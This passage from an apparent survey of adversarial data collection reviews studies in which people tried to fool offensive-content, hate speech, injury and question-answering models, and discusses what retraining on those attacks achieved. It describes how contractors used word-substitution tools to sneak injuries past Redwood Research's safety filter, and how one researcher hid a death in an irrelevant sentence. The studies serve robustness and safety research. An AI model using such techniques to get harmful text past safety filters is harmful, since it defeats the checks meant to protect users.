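| Rounds | Three on single messages, one on conversations | Four | Three, each with a different method |
| Adversarial data | 6,000 offensive messages | 41,255 hateful and harmless entries | 18,910 training snippets |
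| Retraining | BERT, on Wikipedia comments and all rounds so far | RoBERTa, on eleven older datasets and all rounds so far | DeBERTa, with adversarial snippets replacing some ordinary ones |
| Test beyond the attacks | The original Wikipedia test | HateCheck, a separate test suite | 100,033 random story snippets |

### Offensive messages without offensive words

Dinan and colleagues started with a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive. They then asked online workers to write messages that the model would mark as safe but that nobody should send in a friendly chat with a stranger. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each, but the points didn't affect their pay. From the second round on, both the original model and the newest one had to mark a message as safe. The workers themselves judged whether their messages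 were offensive.

The team collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no model to fool. The team mixed both sets with nine times as many harmless messages from a dataset of small talk.

People wrote differently when they were trying to fool the model. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, 13% of the standard messages contained profanity, but none of the adversarial ones did. The adversarial messages more often contained negation (23% against 12%), figurative language (19% against 11%) and remarks that only a reader with some knowledge of the world would find offensive (14% against 8%). They contained less plain bullying (28% against 60%) and more attacks on protected groups (25% against 16%).

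The average worker scored 4.56 points out of 5 against the original model, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. The next table gives F1 for the offensive class, calculated over whole messages.

| Test | Original model | Plus 3,000 standard messages | Plus round 1 | Plus rounds 1 and 2 | Plus all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
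| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design, as they were for BERT on ANLI's first round. The only good check on whether training carried over to later attacks is the test of the round 1 model on round 3. That model still missed most of the new attacks, but it caught 22 of the 100 offensive messages, compared with 7 for a model trained on the same number of standard messages.

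Training on attacks also helped the model detect offensive messages that weren't written as attacks. The final model scored 83.7 on the standard messages, nearly 16 points above the original model and about 4 below the model trained on standard messages.

On the original Wikipedia test, however, the final model's score was more than 5 points lower than the original model's. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, so it caught more of the offensive comments, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 100 offensive comments in the test, the original model would wrongly flag about 14 harmless ones and the final model about 35. One likely reason is that workers supplied offensive messages that looked harmless but no harmless messages that looked offensive, so training pushed the model more toward flagging messages than toward telling the two kinds apart.

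In a fourth round, workers continued a conversation instead of writing a single message. In one conversation, a person mentioned preferring reading to cooking, and the worker replied that reading the menu didn't count, which is an insult only in context. The average score rose again, to 2.89, even though the workers faced the best model from the earlier rounds. Dinan and colleagues also report that 76.8% of messages in this round got past both models, which would normally go with a much higher score, but by either measure the attack had become easier. After retraining, the best model scored 66.4 F1 when it received the conversation and 59.0 when it received only the last message.

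### Hate speech, attacked from both directions

Vidgen and colleagues had annotators look for harmless statements the model flagged as well as hateful ones it missed. Two experts on online hate supervised the annotators, who received training, had daily meetings and earned £16 an hour. The first model was a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 entries from eleven older datasets.

In round 1, annotators attacked the classifier however they liked. For round 2, the researchers gave them 22 kinds of statement, most known to confuse classifiers. The hateful kinds included deliberate misspellings, rhetorical questions and hate phrased in positive words, while the harmless kinds included swearing at an object and quoting hate in order to condemn it. In rounds 3 and 4, annotators took ideas from real hateful posts but had to change them substantially, and in round 4 each annotator concentrated on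 one targeted group.

From round 2 on, half the entries were minimal edits that reversed the correct label. An annotator might replace the group under attack with the local council, negate the attack, or turn an insult into a compliment. The original and the edited version share most of their words, so a classifier that reacts to the name of a group will get one of them wrong. Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's output.

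Supervision revealed that annotators in round 2 wrote many entries from templates, changing only the name of the group. They did this partly to cover every group and partly to exploit a weakness as often as possible. The researchers banned templates because a model quickly learns such patterns. They also found that the model scored lower on entries from annotators whose work it hadn't trained on. After that, they drew about half of each test set from such annotators.

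The share of entries that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three rounds. False alarms fell more than misses, from 64.6% of harmless entries to 23.7%, while misses fell from 49.2% of hateful entries to 31.7%. (These figures follow the paper's table. Its text swaps the two categories, which doesn't match the overall rates.) Across all rounds, the model missed 18.2% of threats but 46.4% of entries that expressed hostility indirectly.

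Unlike the tests in Build it Break it Fix it, each round's test set included entries that had not fooled the model. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Model 2: plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Model 3: plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
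| Model 4: plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on round 1's data doubled the score on round 1 but did not improve the scores on rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2's data raised the scores on those two rounds by about 14 points, although annotators wrote both rounds later. Adding round 3's data made little further difference. A model trained only on round 2's roughly 8,000 entries scored 74.9 on round 4, far above the model trained on nearly 469,000 older entries.

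So the design of round 2 seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds. The experiment can't separate the effects of the edits, the suggested tricks and the annotators' growing skill. Models trained on round 2's data also had an advantage on the tests from later rounds, because half the entries in those rounds were edits of the same kind. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how the retrained models did on the eleven older datasets, so a loss like the one on Wikipedia comments could have gone unnoticed.

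### HateCheck, a test from outside the loop

The falling error rate is weak evidence that the classifier improved. Vidgen and colleagues think the rate understates the improvement, because the annotators became better attackers. But from round 2 the rate also seems to include the edits, which annotators made without feedback and which may have been easier for the model to classify. The entries became harder to judge as well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4. It is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

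A fixed test avoids these problems. Every model gets the same items, so a change in score can't come from a change in the attackers' skill or effort. If other people wrote the items, a model can't score well just by learning its own annotators' habits. And if nobody chose the items because they fooled a particular model, that model doesn't start at a disadvantage.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides such a test, with 3,728 short statements in 29 categories that each test one ability. Eighteen categories cover kinds of hate, such as threats or slurs, and eleven cover harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a denial that a group deserves to suffer. The team based the categories on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flagged people who were quoting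 abuse to object to it.

The researchers made most of the statements by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Five annotators labeled each statement. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the statement and all others from the same template. This left few disputed labels but excluded difficult subjects such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful.

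Röttger and colleagues showed why it is useful to break results down by category. Google's Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, correctly classified 76.6% of the statements. It caught every direct threat, but it correctly classified only 3.8% of the harmless statements that negated a hateful one, and it wrongly flagged more than four-fifths of the statements that objected to hate. A moderator using it at that setting would often have penalised people who argued against abuse.

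Vidgen and colleagues' first model scored 60% on HateCheck, below the 69% it would have scored by labeling every statement hateful. Model 2 scored 91% on hateful statements but only 67% on harmless ones, lower than the first model. Like the classifier in Build it Break it Fix it, it had started flagging too much harmless text. Model 4 scored 95% overall, with 95% on hateful statements and 93% on harmless ones.

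This is much stronger evidence of improvement than the halved error rate, although HateCheck wasn't fully independent. Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects, and the tricks suggested in round 2 target many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and they found 21 matches between the two sets after ignoring capitals and punctuation, far too few to explain the gain. The similarity between the types of statement is a bigger concern, because training on similar statements may have improved the model's HateCheck score even without the exact test items.

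HateCheck's statements also average only nine words, and each presents a single difficulty. A real post might combine several, or depend on an earlier message. Röttger and colleagues therefore take a good score to show only that a model lacks certain weaknesses, and they recommend testing on real posts too. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with up to 27 categories in each.

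### A filter that should almost never fail

A hate speech filter that misses one post in twenty can still be useful, but Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was interested in systems for which a single failure could be a catastrophe. As a harmless substitute for such a system, Ziegler and colleagues used a language model that read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. They counted the fourth sentence as a failure if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

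The researchers did not change the story generator but trained a second model to filter its output. The filter estimated the probability of an injury in each proposed sentence. If the estimate was above a threshold, the generator generated a new sentence, up to 100 times.

The team had hoped for "many nines" of reliability, where three nines means 99.9%. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler contrasted this goal with academic work on robustness, where a model might withstand only half the attacks on a standard image test.

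Most of the reliability came from a very strict threshold. The filter rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of harm above about 0.2%, and so discarded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. This barely affected the quality of the stories. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, the filtered ones won about 49% of the time, with ties counting as half a win. Ziegler pointed out that a story can continue in many good ways, so the generator could easily produce another sentence. A strict filter would probably reduce quality more in a task with few good answers, such as choosing a move in Go.

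To measure the failure rate of the whole system, the researchers had to allow for repeated tries. A violent scene may need 20 attempts before the filter accepts a sentence, and each attempt gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. A simple count of mistakes among accepted sentences would give such scenes too little weight. Their estimate was

F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x), with w(x) = 1 / p(x)

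where the sums cover accepted sentences, x is the opening of the story, y is the new sentence, and p(x) is the share of new sentences that the filter accepts for that opening. The value of c is 1 if the sentence contains an injury and 0 if it doesn't. If the filter accepts one sentence in 20 for some opening, an accepted sentence there counts 20 times.

By this measure, the filter failed about 3.0 times per 100,000 outputs before any adversarial training, so it was already more than 99.99% reliable. After three rounds, the estimate was 2.2, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The first and last filters each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in randomly sampled sentences. Together, the four filters that the team compared made four different mistakes, and the researchers considered only one of them a clear injury.

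### Three ways to attack the filter

Because failures were rare in random samples, the team needed people to search for them. In the first round, contractors wrote a story opening and a final sentence while watching the filter's score. They could submit an example if its score fell below 5% and they still thought it described an injury. The team trained the filter on 1,492 snippets from this round.

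In the second round, GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' examples in many ways, and people checked the versions that the filter had accepted, which is much faster than writing new ones. This produced 12,514 training snippets, though only 21% contained an injury.

For the third round, contractors received a violent snippet and two tools for disguising it. One highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score. The other opened a menu of plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor had to judge which changes still left the injury in the text. In one example, a character expected to search through a hundred bodies for a survivor. A contractor spent 23 minutes replacing words and rewriting, which lowered the filter's score from 67% to 0.2%, although the snippet still mentioned the bodies. This round added 4,904 training snippets.

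Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, much as in the matched comparison for ANLI.

They also tried to train a language model to attack the filter by itself. Its examples were repetitive, and many were harmless sentences that the filter had rejected. The underlying difficulty was that no program could reliably tell whether a sentence really described an injury, and one that could would have made a better filter.

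### Time to find a failure

A fooling rate works when attackers submit separate attempts, but contractors with these tools might change a sentence dozens of times while watching the score, and it's unclear how many attempts to count. Ziegler and colleagues instead divided the total time spent attacking a filter by the number of successful examples.

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
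|---|---|---|
| With the tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

In ten hours with the tools, contractors would find about 46 failures in the first filter and 23 in the last. Without the tools, the 95% confidence interval for the time to find one failure in the last filter was 31 to 67 minutes, so the true time could have increased by a factor well below or above two.

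In the main experiment, the researchers assigned contractors to a different filter each day in random order, without telling them which one it was. The contractors therefore did roughly the same amount of skilled work on each filter, a safeguard that ANLI and the hate speech rounds lacked. Other contractors then checked that each submitted example contained an injury.

Measuring how long it takes to construct a failure can reveal differences that random sampling would miss. At 3 failures per 100,000 outputs, a tester would have to read about 33,000 random outputs to find one failure, whereas a contractor with the tools could construct one in 13 minutes. The failure rate shows how often ordinary use goes wrong, while the construction time shows how much work a deliberate attack takes. Here adversarial training doubled the construction time and had no measurable effect on the failure rate in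 ordinary use.

The time needed to find a failure also depends on who is attacking and what counts as a success. Contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody had died in the past. A researcher using the same tools took about an hour to get an unmistakable death past the filter, by hiding it in a long, irrelevant sentence about military planning. A developer can't infer from the 26-minute average how long the worst failures would take to find.

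### The team's second thoughts

By August 2022, Ziegler was calling the results "a little bit disappointing". He told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad, so the filter had to decide many ambiguous cases. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, the people labeling the test set couldn't answer "unsure", which made the problem worse. Ziegler would have preferred a narrow definition for testing and a broader one for training, to leave a margin of safety.

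The following month, Ziegler, under the username dmz, published a harsher assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He described the team's original announcement as too positive and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random stories or removed the most blatant failures.

A follow-up test also cast doubt on what the filter had learned. When the researchers raised the threshold to 50%, the filter accepted more than 99% of the held-out snippets from the third round, though most contained injuries. At the strict threshold, it may have become harder to fool because it recognised the style of the contractors' attacks, without getting much better at recognising injuries. That would explain why attacks took twice as long but the filter did no better on ordinary stories. The researchers suspected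 that this accounted for much of the gain, but hadn't tested it directly.

dmz didn't conclude that adversarial training fails, since the team's own choices could explain the weak results. The filter was small, and the instructions rewarded contractors for driving the score down rather than for finding serious injuries, so it had few blatant failures to learn from. The researchers had also updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and many contractors kept reusing a few simple tactics. With many smaller rounds, the filter might have learned those tactics and forced attackers to write examples that looked like ordinary stories. Instead of trying this on the injury filter, the team moved to simpler tasks in which a program could check the answers.

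## A randomised experiment: adversarial against ordinary questions

ANLI and *Beat the AI* compared adversarial data with older datasets by other writers, so the datasets differed in more than whether the writers had a model to fool. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of the other differences by randomly assigning people to either try to fool a model or write ordinary questions. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a wide range of tests from other sources.

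### Three groups of writers

The task was extractive question answering. Kaushik and colleagues took 10,000 short passages from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and 741 online workers wrote questions about them and marked the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions without a model. Both models were trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

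All three groups received the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers with a model to fool earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay. Kaushik and colleagues used the same 40% F1 threshold as *Beat the AI* to decide whether an answer was wrong.

Random assignment spread careful and careless workers roughly evenly across the three groups, and with 741 writers any chance imbalance is probably small. If workers had chosen their own task, the bonus might have attracted the most careful people, and a model trained on their questions might have done well because of that care rather than because they were trying to fool a model. All three groups also used the same passages, so differences in the passages' subject or length can't explain the results.

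Some differences between the groups remain because they are part of what Kaushik and colleagues were testing. Workers in the adversarial groups had a different goal, saw a model's answers and could earn more. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding which kind of data to pay for. Finding out whether the feedback or the bonus changed the questions would require more groups.

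### Successful attacks, all attempts and ordinary questions

For each of the two models, Kaushik and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. One contained only questions that had fooled the model. Another was a random sample of everything the same group had written, including the questions the model answered correctly. A third came from the workers who had no model. The random sample makes it possible to split the overall difference in a trained model's score into two parts:

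fooled − standard = (random − standard) + (fooled − random)

Here each word stands for the score of a model trained on that set. The first bracket is the effect of asking people to fool a model, and the second is the effect of then discarding their failed attempts. For example, a model might score 40 after training on standard questions, 37 after training on the random sample and 32 after training on successful attacks. Adversarial collection would then have lowered the score by 8 points, 3 from asking people to attack and 5 from keeping only their successes.

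Random assignment prevents selection bias only in the first bracket. Workers who were good at fooling the model wrote more of the successful questions, so the fooled set reflects their habits more than the random sample does.

### Better on attacks, worse elsewhere

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets and tested them on the questions from *Beat the AI*, among others. The table gives RoBERTa's exact match (EM) scores.

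| Test questions | RoBERTa trained on standard questions | RoBERTa trained on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Written against BiDAF | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| Written against BERT | 20.0 | 30.2 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.9 |

The gain on the last row is the most informative, because the training questions had fooled BERT and the test questions had fooled RoBERTa. Different people wrote the two sets, in different years. Training on attacks against BERT therefore helped the model with attacks against another model, although it still missed nearly four out of five of those questions. The targeted model's disadvantage, which Phang and colleagues warned about, applies to both columns, so it can't explain the difference between them.

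The out-of-domain tests were the twelve datasets in MRQA, the collection that Bartolo and colleagues had used for their synthetic questions. BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve after training on standard questions than after training on questions that had fooled it. Both training sets had the same number of questions about the same kind of passage. On BioASQ, which asks about biomedical research, BERT scored 35.1 EM after standard training and 23.5 after adversarial training, or a third fewer correct answers.

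DROP, which has many numerical questions, was an exception because training on adversarial questions improved scores on it. But its creators had also used a model in the loop, so this gain is consistent with those on the *Beat the AI* questions. Averaging DROP with the other eleven datasets would understate how much adversarial training lowered scores on tests not designed to fool a model.

### Why failed attacks made better training data

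Models trained on the random samples of attempts were usually better than models trained on the successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues were training new models, which also need practice with the plain questions that the attacked model already answers correctly. Selecting only the successful attacks removes most of that practice.

Selection probably also concentrates faulty questions, as it does when organisers screen tests against current models. Trying to fool a model seems to produce slightly more faulty questions even before any selection. In a later randomised study, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022), other workers checked multiple-choice questions and found 88.7% of the adversarial ones valid, compared with 92.0% of the standard ones.

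A third possible explanation is that people who find a kind of question that works have good reason to write it again, as some of DynaSent's workers did. A random sample of attempts also includes the questions people tried before they found one that worked. Kaushik and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these three explanations, and all of them may be true.

*Beat the AI*, unlike ANLI, kept only successful attacks. This may partly explain why training RoBERTa on its own failures slightly lowered its score on Natural Questions, although the study had no random sample of attempts for comparison.

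### The questions people ask when they want to win

Having a model to fool also changed the kinds of questions people asked. Romero Diaz and colleagues, reviewing the experiment, noted that workers without a model often wrote questions beginning with "who" or "when", while the adversarial questions mostly used "what" and "how". More of the adversarial questions had numbers as answers.

This could happen with, for example, a passage about a bridge that names one engineer and gives four measurements. "Who designed the bridge?" has only one plausible answer, and a model can find it by looking for a person's name. "How long is the middle span?" has four candidate answers, and the model has to work out which measurement refers to the middle span. A worker who tries both kinds of question will soon notice that the second kind earns the bonus.

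Sugawara and colleagues checked whether the shift also occurs with other texts and another format. They randomly assigned workers to write either standard or adversarial questions, each with four answer options. The passages came from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to law school admission exams. Workers in the adversarial group could try three times to fool UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets, and earned an extra dollar if they succeeded. The researchers collected 4,340 questions, half of each kind.

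The adversarial writers again relied on a few types of question. They asked "how many" more often, and they used generic questions that fit almost any passage, such as "which of the following is correct?" Standard writers spread their questions more evenly across types and asked more that began with "why" and "how". The two studies agree that adversarial writers ask more questions about numbers, but they disagree about "how" questions in general, perhaps because "how many" counts as both a number question and a "how" question.

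Even among valid questions, the adversarial ones were harder, and much more so for models than for humans. Human accuracy fell from 89.0% on standard questions to 85.7% on adversarial ones, while the average accuracy of eight models that the workers had not attacked fell from 81.6% to 67.4%. Sugawara and colleagues didn't test which kind of question trains better models, so their study supports Kaushik and colleagues' account of how the questions change, but not the claim that this change harms training.

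That claim is plausible, because a model trained on fewer "who" and "when" questions has less relevant training for datasets that contain many of them. More training on numbers would also help explain the gain on DROP. To test the claim directly, researchers could match the question types in the adversarial and standard sets and repeat the training. If the out-of-domain loss disappeared, the mix of question types would be the cause.

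### Mixing in ordinary data

Kaushik and colleagues also trained the models on their new questions combined with the original training data, about 23,000 examples from Natural Questions. The pattern was similar. Adversarial questions usually helped more on adversarial tests, and standard questions usually helped more on out-of-domain tests.

This is compatible with *Beat the AI*, where adding all of SQuAD to the adversarial questions removed the loss on ordinary questions, because those ordinary questions also came from SQuAD. Adding data from the same source as a test reliably raises the score on that test, but the higher score is little evidence of how well a model would do on biomedical articles or school textbooks.

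The proportion of adversarial to ordinary examples may matter as well. In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) varied it while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Their "human-adversarial" examples are pairs of nearly identical texts with different labels, like the edited statements in Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech data, and nobody wrote them to fool a particular model. For one task, they trained BERT on 2,000 film reviews, including some positive ones that people had edited to make them negative. Each edited review replaced an ordinary negative one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

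| Positive reviews with an edited negative twin | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Edited film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 88.2 | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 90.1 | 88.9 | 77.8 | 89.2 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 88.7 | 73.7 | 89.3 |
| 90% | 87.0 | 86.9 | 70.4 | 92.9 |

The model scored higher on the edited-review test when it trained on more pairs. On the other three tests, a small share of pairs did no harm or helped a little, and a very large share made the model worse. A developer who chose the mixture using only the edited-review scores in the last column would have chosen the one that did worst on the other three tests.

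In two biomedical tasks, the right share of pairs had a much larger effect. F1 rose from 47.6 to 62.9 when a model had to detect combinations of keywords, and from 39.4 to 55.3 when it had to identify a relationship between chemicals and proteins. Elangovan and colleagues recommend a share of 10% to 30% as a rough rule of thumb. However, the tweet scores varied a lot between runs, and with RoBERTa instead of BERT, a share of only 10% lowered the score on tweets from 76.6% to 68.7%. The best share for questions written to fool a model could also be quite different.

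### A second experiment with the opposite result

The closest later replication is *Models in the Loop*, in which Bartolo and colleagues also assigned workers at random, gave them passages from a common pool and tested the trained models on the same twelve MRQA datasets. Models trained on 2,000 adversarial questions scored an average of 6.8 F1 points higher than models trained on 2,000 ordinary ones. They scored higher on all twelve datasets, including BioASQ, where their F1 was 66.9 compared with 61.5.

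Two datasets account for much of the difference. F1 rose by 20.1 points on SearchQA and by 15.3 points on DROP, where earlier studies also found a large gain. Without those two, the average gain was still 4.7 points in favour of the adversarial questions.

The result is also unlikely to be due to chance in one batch of questions. Bartolo and colleagues repeated the comparison with writers who could use one of three versions of a question generator trained on SQuAD. With the original comparison, that gives four pairs of set-ups that differ only in whether the writers had a model to fool. The researchers could also run the model on questions from writers who weren't trying to fool it, and so measure a fooling rate for both groups.

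| Suggestions given to writers | Fooling rate, no model to fool | Fooling rate, model to fool | MRQA F1, no model to fool | MRQA F1, model to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 1.86% | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| The generator's likeliest questions | 0.62% | 2.25% | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions the model gets wrong | 4.02% | 4.66% | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Questions the model is least sure about | 2.77% | 2.41% | 53.2 | 58.4 |

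Writers who were trying to fool the model produced better training data in every row, by between 0.7 and 6.8 points. In the last row, they fooled it slightly less often than the writers who weren't trying to, but their questions trained a model that scored 5.2 points higher. Bartolo and colleagues' own results count against their use of the fooling rate as a sign of how diverse and useful the training data is. Writers who weren't attacking but received questions the model got wrong fooled it twice as often as unaided attackers (4.02% against 1.86%), yet their questions trained a worse model (54.3 F1 against 58.8).

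Both experiments suggest that attacks that succeed more often don't make better training data. Their results differ on whether trying to fool a model helps at all on text from other sources, and several differences in design could explain this.

One is the share of successful attacks. Unaided workers fooled Bartolo and colleagues' stronger model less than 2% of the time, so nearly all the adversarial training questions were failed attempts. This makes them comparable to Kaushik and colleagues' random samples and very different from a set made only of successes. Three workers also checked each question, a stricter procedure than in the earlier study, which should have removed more of the faulty ones.

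The amount of data may also matter. Bartolo and colleagues point out that 2,000 examples is a small training set and that adversarial data tends to help more when data is scarce, probably because the examples are more varied. Their results give this some support, since the advantage of adversarial data on MRQA shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0 (60.1 against 56.1) when they added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set. It might shrink further, or reverse, with tens of thousands of ordinary questions, but they didn't test that.

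The passages differed too. Kaushik and colleagues' workers saw only the start of an article, while Bartolo and colleagues' passages could be several times as long, which gives an attacker more material for varied questions. Changing one of these features at a time could show which matter. The two experiments don't support a general rule that adversarial questions are better or worse for training than ordinary ones, but they do give developers good reason to keep the failed attempts and to test on data that nobody wrote as an attack.

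### One round against the models of 2020

Both experiments used small models that could do little except mark spans of text. Neither shows what would happen with a current language model, which has seen an enormous variety of questions before any fine-tuning. More generally, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025) describes the effect of fine-tuning on performance outside the training distribution as little understood.

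Kaushik and colleagues also collected only one round of attacks. BERT and ELECTRA stayed the same throughout, so a worker who found that numerical questions paid well could keep writing them. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the out-of-domain losses came from stopping too early, and they ran twenty rounds to test this.

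## Twenty rounds: does adversarial data win in the long run?

Wallace and colleagues expected one round of adversarial data collection to cover a few of one model's weaknesses well but the rest of the task badly. They expected many rounds of attacking and retraining to cover most of what the task requires. If so, adversarial data could start out worse than standard data and end up better, and a study of only one to three rounds would not show the change.

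Suppose a passage describes a sea voyage. In the first round, workers notice that the model can't work out how long the voyage lasted, so they write dozens of hypotheses about dates. Once the retrained model can handle dates, they might try sentences where it is unclear who "he" is, and later, hypotheses about what the captain must have known. People writing without a model have no such reason to change what they write about, so their twentieth batch may look much like their first.

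### Three arms, ten passages

Wallace and colleagues collected NLI data in three ways, with 550 hypotheses per round for twenty rounds:

- In the standard arm, workers wrote hypotheses with no model to fool.
- In the fixed-model arm, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the retrained-model arm, they tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round with the data collected so far.

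Comparing the fixed-model arm with the standard arm shows the effect of having a model to fool, and comparing it with the retrained-model arm shows the effect of updating that model. ANLI had mixed these two effects together.

Twenty rounds produced about 11,000 hypotheses per arm, all about the same ten passages. That is an average of 1,100 per passage, enough for writers to run out of obvious things to say. The study is therefore a good test of what happens "in the limit", as its title puts it, though it is a poor way to measure a model's performance on unfamiliar texts.

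The main test was a set of about 1,000 examples that experts wrote about these passages without a model. Like HateCheck, the hate speech test, it was fixed, and none of its examples were chosen for fooling a model.

### The crossover

Standard data produced the best model for the first four rounds. Data collected against the retrained model then overtook it, and the final model trained on that data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data.

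An accuracy of 84.4% means an error rate of 15.6%. If that is 26% lower than the standard arm's error rate, the standard arm's rate was

15.6 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 21.1%

On 1,000 examples, that is about 156 errors instead of 211. People scored 93.2%, which would be 68 errors. The adversarial data closed about 38% of the gap between the standard model and people.

The difference of about 5.5 points is probably too large to be an accident of which test examples the experts wrote. Its standard error would be about 1.7 points if the two models had answered separate random samples of 1,000 examples, and it is usually smaller when both models answer the same examples, as they did here. But the examples concern only ten passages, and each arm ran only once. With other workers or other passages, the crossover might have come earlier or later.

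A team that stopped this test after three rounds, as ANLI's did, would have concluded that standard data was better. This supports the claim that early results can mislead, but it doesn't show that adversarial data generally takes five rounds to overtake standard data. Four rounds of this test produced about 2,200 hypotheses per arm, while ANLI's first round had 18,946 examples. In *Models in the Loop*, adversarial questions were already ahead after one round of 2,000. The crossover probably depends on the task, the passages, and the number and size of the rounds.

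### Variety, difficulty and fewer clues

To explain the result, Wallace and colleagues compared the text of the hypotheses. Those from the adversarial rounds had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, were more difficult, and contained fewer annotation artifacts.

Variety matters a lot when there are only ten passages, because the 900th hypothesis about a passage adds little if it rewords the 50th. A worker facing a retrained model has a financial reason to avoid such repeats, since the model has probably learned to handle them.

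Retraining can work against artifacts in a similar way. If many workers write contradictions by adding "not", the model learns to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Another worker can then fool the model and earn a bonus with a true statement that contains "not", and that example makes the word a less reliable clue in the next round's training data. Kiela and colleagues had argued that attackers would eventually remove a dataset's biases this way, by exploiting them. The twenty-round data had fewer artifacts, which is some evidence that this happens, although some may remain.

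The variety also contrasts sharply with the single-round experiments, in which people trying to fool a model relied on a few types of question, many of them about numbers. This contrast fits the idea that attacking one model narrows the data and repeatedly updating the model widens it again, but the tasks differed, so the comparison isn't direct.

The analysis also does not establish which property improved the model, because adversarial collection made the data more varied, more difficult and less affected by artifacts all at once. A researcher could separate these effects by, for example, training on a subset of the adversarial hypotheses that was no more varied than the standard ones. If the advantage remained, variety would not be the main cause.

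### Twice the price

The 26% reduction in errors comes from comparing equal numbers of examples, but an adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one. A developer could have bought about 22,000 standard hypotheses for the price of 11,000 adversarial ones. A fairer comparison for someone on a budget would be between adversarial data after ten rounds and standard data after twenty.

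Discarded examples explain only a small part of the extra cost. To keep 100 hypotheses, a team has to collect about 159 in the retrained-model arm, where 37% fail the label check, and about 143 in the standard arm, where 30% fail. That is 11% more, so the rest of the extra cost must come from other sources, such as the bonuses and the time it takes to think of an attack.

The price of adversarial data is easier to justify when standard examples have stopped helping, which may well happen after 1,000 hypotheses about the same passage. A developer who can get new passages could instead spend the money on standard examples about more subjects. The study didn't compare adversarial data with that option.

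### ALBERT, HANS and MNLI

Data collected by attacking one model might improve only that model. To check, Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, another variant of BERT, on each arm's data and evaluated it on the same expert-written test.

| Training data | ALBERT's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.1% | 169 |
| Fixed model | 84.6% | 154 |
| Retrained model | 85.8% | 142 |

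The results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts. Having a model to fool raised the score by 1.5 points, and updating that model raised it by another 1.2. However, errors fell by 16% in total, compared with 26% for the original model, and gaps of 12 or 15 errors in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. The choice of model also mattered about as much as the choice of data. With standard data, ALBERT scored about 4 points higher than the original model.

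The researchers then used two tests from outside the study. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a model that only compares words may predict that it does. The mismatched part of MNLI uses kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data.

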